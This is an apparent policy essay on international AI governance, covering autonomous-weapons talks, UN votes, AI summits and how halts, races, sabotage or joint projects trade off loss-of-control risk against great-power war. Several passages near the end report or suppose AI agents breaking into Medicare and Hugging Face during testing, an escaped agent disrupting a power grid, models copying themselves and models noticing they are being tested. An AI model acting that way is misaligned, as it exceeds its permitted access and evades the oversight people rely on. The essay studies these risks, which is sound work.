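While Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing about rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers, which were banned in 1995. The treaty's members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

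UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. At the five-day conference, a clear majority supported the more modest goal of a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".

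Supporters then gave up one point after another. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, supporters had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and dropped "prohibitions and restrictions".

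A group of government experts now has two years to develop this instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity. Both are partly right, because the experts now have a defined task and a deadline, but any member, including Russia and the United States, can still block binding rules at the end.

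Løvold criticizes the outcome and blames both powers. Russia is the only country he names as refusing the text in the final hours. He describes the United States mainly as weakening earlier drafts, both that week and in September, when the expert group adopted a diluted report.

China's position is harder to classify because it has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but defines them so narrowly that few armed forces would want the weapons covered. For example, a weapon would count only if it were impossible to switch off once started.

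States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a forum where no single country can block the text, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties, and an autonomous-weapons treaty without them would not cover the encounters most likely to lead to a great-power war. It might still discourage other countries from buying such weapons.

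### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how few states object. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In December 2025, it backed further work towards an agreement by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the later one, and Russia voted against both. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee supported a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons. The committee considers disarmament proposals before the full Assembly votes on them.

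A resolution on AI in nuclear command was more divisive. It asked nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to publish policies committing them to do so. The First Committee approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control, both on its own and with China, so its vote does not necessarily mean that it opposes the principle. It suggests instead that Washington would rather make such promises itself than have other countries define them.

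None of these resolutions binds anyone. They do make it harder for a government to claim that the rules it opposes have little support.

### The UN panel, the summits and the institutes

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025. The panel must report on the evidence every year without prescribing policy. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments in which companies and researchers also take part, and the Assembly scheduled the first two for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments need not act on the findings of either body. Neither body covers military AI, so they can help with loss of control but can do little about war.

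The AI summits began with a stronger focus on loss of control. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models and mentioned problems of control. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This was the most specific commitment of the series, but it was voluntary, and Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows that a company can rewrite such a promise.

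The later summits turned to economic benefits and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including both the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Agreement was wider partly because governments were asked to do less about safety.

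The network of AI institutes has the narrower job of comparing how its members test advanced models. Ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan and Kenya, set it up in November 2024, and it has since dropped "safety" from its name. China is not a member. Members have run joint tests, but none has to accept another's results or stop a model that fails, so the network is far from the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose. It could still make such a treaty easier to agree, since governments that already use the same tests would have less to argue about.

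### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. They say they will test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. China and Russia have not joined. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which the final version left out.

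The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of conferences on military AI, known as REAIM. More than 60 countries, including China, supported a general call for responsible use at The Hague in 2023. About as many endorsed a more detailed text in Seoul in 2024, which included human control over nuclear decisions, but China declined. At the third conference, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

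Armed forces can use these texts to write their own rules, and testing reduces the chance of an accident even if a rival doesn't test. But the texts do little about how American and Chinese weapons would react to each other, because the two countries have never endorsed the same detailed text.

### What the governments want

Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and would not allow anything that could control or stifle AI. He also called AI almost completely good but with "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully, Interfax-Ukraine reports. Consistent with both remarks, his administration accepts a hotline, an exchange of testing methods and, by Bessent's account, limits on military autonomy, but resists rules that an international body would set or that would slow American companies. Bessent also argues that keeping the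 American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Some American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party made gains in the November elections, but Trump still conducts foreign policy, and a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

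China's government talks more readily about human control and international rules. When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough for global governance, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China's official AI safety framework also lists loss of control as a danger. But China has not agreed to slow down. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump had called similar fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

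Each government thus suspected that warnings about loss of control were a way of helping the other. In the race models, such suspicion is one of the obstacles to restraint. Beijing also has a practical reason for its position. American companies lead, so a halt today would keep China in second place, whereas a country can promise "human control" and still train larger models.

Middle powers such as Britain, France, Canada, South Korea and Australia have few frontier AI companies of their own and no way to restrain those based elsewhere. They have hosted the AI summits, built testing institutes and supported common rules, partly to gain a say in decisions made in Washington and Beijing. They also want their own AI industries, which helps to explain why Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit.

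Many poorer states care most about getting computing power, skills and models that work in their languages. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build these capacities. Asia Times (2026) reports that China followed this up by forming partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. A treaty that restricted chips or large models would make it harder for these states to get technology they do not yet have, so they have reason to ask for access in return for joining.

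Their interests in military AI are different. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, and at the November conference it said the convention's credibility would depend on the decision on a mandate. A country that cannot afford the most advanced weapons may expect others to use them against it.

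## Can a measure against one risk make the other worse?

Governments' agreements so far require little, so they create little danger of their own. Stronger measures could reduce one risk and increase the other. A halt to AI development might stop anyone from building a system that nobody can control, but the participating countries might have to enforce it with missiles. Threats of sabotage might stop a rival from becoming too strong, but only if hackers can get into its laboratories. Governments could reduce these trade-offs by designing the measures well.

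### Four futures compared

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. Countries could agree to build and then use an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. The US government could run a national project to reach superintelligence first and take control of AI development worldwide. Governments could regulate companies lightly, as most do now. Or the great powers could hold each other back with threats of sabotage, as in MAIM.

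| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

None of the futures is rated low for loss of control and high for war, or the reverse. If the ratings are right, the two risks mostly rise and fall together, because racing contributes to both.

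However, Barnett and Scher favour a halt and later helped write MIRI's draft agreement for one. The halt's low ratings also seem to apply to a halt that works, since their paper's table lists the difficulty of setting one up as a separate drawback. If one country cheated successfully while the others stopped, it could gain the lead its rivals feared.

An appendix to their paper lists other assumptions that critics reject. The high ratings for loss of control depend on alignment being very hard. If it were easy, a US national project would be less likely to lose control of its AI, but its leaders could then use an obedient superintelligence to dominate everyone else. The high misuse rating for light regulation depends on the assumption that defences can't keep up with new weapons, which people who see AI as a normal technology doubt. The national project's high war rating depends on the assumption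 that China would notice the project and might threaten war over it. Burdette and Demelash at RAND judged a preventive war unlikely.

### Enforcing a halt without starting a war

MIRI's draft agreement would let members use force, as a last resort, against a project aimed at superintelligence. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, also accepts that military force might be necessary in extreme cases. It argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. Their willingness to enforce it makes the threat of force more credible, but also makes a war over a mistaken accusation more likely. The threat would be most dangerous against the United States and China, the countries that matter most to the agreement, because both have nuclear weapons.

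The danger would also add up, because a halt might last for decades. Suppose there were a 0.5 percent chance each year that a suspected breach led to a strike on a nuclear power. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one strike would be about 14 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, the yearly chance would have to be at most about 1 in 3,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how reliable the agreement would have to be to be rated a low war risk.

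Scher and colleagues reply that humanity could probably survive a war over AI, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would plausibly kill everyone. This is a reason to accept some risk of war by striking an AI project, but only if that project would otherwise have built such a superintelligence. A strike on a harmless data centre could start a war without preventing anything.

Force would matter less if countries wanted to comply anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a mutual moratorium can be in each state's interest if losing control would be harmful enough, and argues that governments increasingly see the harm as severe. But a government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would also have a stronger reason to bomb a country it suspected of cheating.

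Graduated responses would reduce the conflict, and MIRI's draft already puts explanations and sanctions before force. For a stand-off based on sabotage, Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding large jumps in severity and giving each side clear ways to back down, both of which a halt also needs.

These steps work only if there is time for them. A country with 10,000 hidden H100 chips could reach the draft's training limit in about three days, leaving little time for anything but an attack, while a country with 100 would need about 290 days. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest that countries could dismantle data centres and chip factories, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But people need many of the same chips to run existing AI models, which MIRI's draft would allow them to keep using.

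### Keeping a safe lead without frightening a rival

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to spend more time on safety. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. His best argument is that a careful country can't protect anyone if a careless one builds superintelligence first.

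Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that relying on an American lead would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. China would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. The United States would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

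The lead would have to be long enough for the extra safety work but short enough not to frighten China. Scher and colleagues estimated a lead of about six months. That won't be enough if alignment takes decades, as MIRI expects, and the United States hardly needs it if alignment is easy. The plan makes most sense if a few extra months would decide whether alignment succeeds, which nobody can know in advance. Patell and Guest add that a frightened rival might develop AI more recklessly to keep up, which would increase the risk of losing control even without a war.

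Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that China would attack. Without firm evidence of superintelligence, leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a programme that looks harmless. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Warning them might persuade one president to slow down but lead another to attack.

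The leader could reduce this fear by limiting what it can do with its lead. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees" because they would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. The United States set a partial precedent during the Cold War, when it at times designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

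Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, and using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities. A specification would reassure China only if developers could make the model follow it and the United States could not secretly rewrite it. This requires progress in both alignment and verification. Some of the measures that might most reassure a rival therefore rely on technology that does not exist yet.

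### Sabotage and safety

Barnett and Scher point out that for threats of sabotage to work, AI companies would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but let rival governments see their progress and interfere with it. Few defences can do both. A flaw that lets Chinese spies read an American company's messages might also let a criminal gang copy its best model, and the gang could then lose control of it.

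Sabotage could also damage safety work. An attacker who corrupted training data to slow a project might unintentionally change the model's aims or disable the software meant to detect misbehaviour. The developer might then blame its own training methods for damage the attacker did, or blame a foreign government for something the model did.

MAIM's defenders answer that states would sabotage threatening projects anyway. Barnett and Scher rate loss of control as less likely under threats of sabotage than under light regulation. But they warn that even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. They also ask whether states could keep sabotaging each other, because each attack may show the victim which weakness to fix.

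Agreed monitoring would reduce the need for weak security. If China could check how American companies used their chips, the companies could guard their models as closely as they liked. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly over each other's territory to observe military activity, although the United States and Russia have since left it. The United States and China could also agree to limit any sabotage to power and cooling, and to leave models, training data and safety tools alone. Barnett and Scher think that with enough monitoring, the stand-off would begin to resemble an agreed halt.

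### One project with nobody to check it

A single world project would remove the pressure to cut corners, but it would also remove the competitors who might expose its mistakes or resist its owner. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home, because superintelligence would offer enormous power to coerce and manipulate people. Barnett and Scher list an authoritarian power grab among the ways a US national project could fail, along with the opposite problem, in which leaders worry so much about abuse that they never use the system.

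A halt carries a milder form of this danger, since whoever controls the world's advanced chips has great power even if nobody is building superintelligence. Barnett and Scher reply that any safe route to superintelligence needs some central control. They think a treaty with the same rules for every member is less likely to lead to tyranny than control by one country. A central project would also be easier to stop, because governments would have fewer developers to coordinate.

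Shared control would make abuse harder but could make the project less stable. Suppose three governments run it, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting a leader who wants to use it to dominate the others' citizens as well as its own. If one government could use the system alone, a single such leader would be enough for abuse. If all three had to approve every use, all three would need such leaders, and the chance of that is 0.1 percent. But if each government also had an independent 10 percent chance of leaving, the chance that at least one would leave is 27 percent. A government that left with a copy of the model could restart the race from a more dangerous point.

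The partners could therefore require everyone's consent to train or use a model, but let any one of them stop the work. They could also divide the equipment or access keys so that no government could run the model alone. Even then, every partner would have to trust that the others had no secret copy. Rendall and colleagues note that proposals for an international monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.

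### Measures that help with both

Preventing a war would also help prevent loss of control. *The Closing Window* argues that a long war between the United States and China could make cooperation on AI impossible, even if leaders on both sides came to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Each side might also develop more advanced AI in the hope of winning. Hotlines and human control of nuclear weapons therefore help with both risks, although they do not directly address a misaligned system in peacetime.

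Incident warnings affect both risks more directly. If an American AI agent escaped and disrupted a Chinese power grid, a quick call from Washington could help engineers contain the agent and let Beijing know that the disruption was not an attack. This would work only if Washington knew about the escape and Beijing believed the explanation.

Securing model weights helps prevent theft and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere. It also keeps powerful models away from groups that might provoke a crisis between the great powers. But some analysts expect spying to make any lead in AI short-lived, so a country that could no longer steal its rival's models might be more afraid of falling behind. Sharing some information about capabilities could offset this fear without giving away the models.

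Testing before release can reveal dangerous behaviour. Sharing the results could correct a rival's exaggerated fears, but it could also confirm the rival's fears if a model turned out to be an excellent hacker. Some models can tell when they are being tested. The agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so companies need to check their models in isolation before giving them internet access, even for internal work.

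Rivals can also do research together. Rendall and colleagues think joint work on safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that it would make the first developer of superintelligence more likely to know how to align it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways to measure underground nuclear explosions. The treaty that needed these methods was signed in 1974 and came into force in 1990. Verification research is easier to share than some safety research, because a method that makes AI follow orders reliably could also make it a better weapon.

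Resilience could make coming second less frightening. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that handles AI accidents well could eventually do better than one that got advanced AI first. Suppose the leader gains 100 units of benefit from AI each year but loses 40 to accidents, while a country that starts two years later gains 100 and loses only 10. The second country catches up in total net benefit six years after the leader started. This supports Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, but it assumes that the leader neither gains a decisive military advantage nor causes a disaster from which nobody recovers.

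The table shows how the main measures could affect each risk.

| Measure | Loss of control | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| Halt, with force as a last resort | Keeps anyone from building a system too dangerous to control | Ends the race, but a strike on a suspected cheat could start a war |
| Race for a safe lead | Gives the leader time for safety work, but pushes rivals to cut corners | Gives a rival a reason to attack before it falls too far behind |
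| Threats of sabotage | Slow risky projects, but weak security lets models leak and attacks can damage safeguards | May deter a bid for dominance, but attacks can escalate |
| Single joint project | Removes pressure to cut corners, but leaves no competitor to notice mistakes | Ends rivalry between members, but may threaten countries outside |
| Export controls | Give the leader time, which it may not spend on safety | Delay a rival's rise, but may make it fear permanent weakness |
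| Chip registers and inspections | Reveal large forbidden training runs | Reassure rivals, but also show them where to strike |
| Incident warnings | Help other countries to contain an escaped system | Keep an accident from looking like an attack |
| Secure model weights | Make theft and self-copying harder | Keep models from groups that could provoke a crisis, but make a lead last longer |
| Testing before release | Finds some dangerous behaviour in time to fix it | Corrects exaggerated fears, but may confirm justified ones |
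| Joint safety and verification research | Spreads knowledge of how to align and monitor AI | Makes promises easier to check, but may improve a rival's weapons |
| Resilience | Limits the damage from failures that people can survive | Makes falling behind less dangerous |
| Hotlines and human control of nuclear weapons | Preserve the peace that cooperation on AI needs | Give leaders time and information to stop an escalation |
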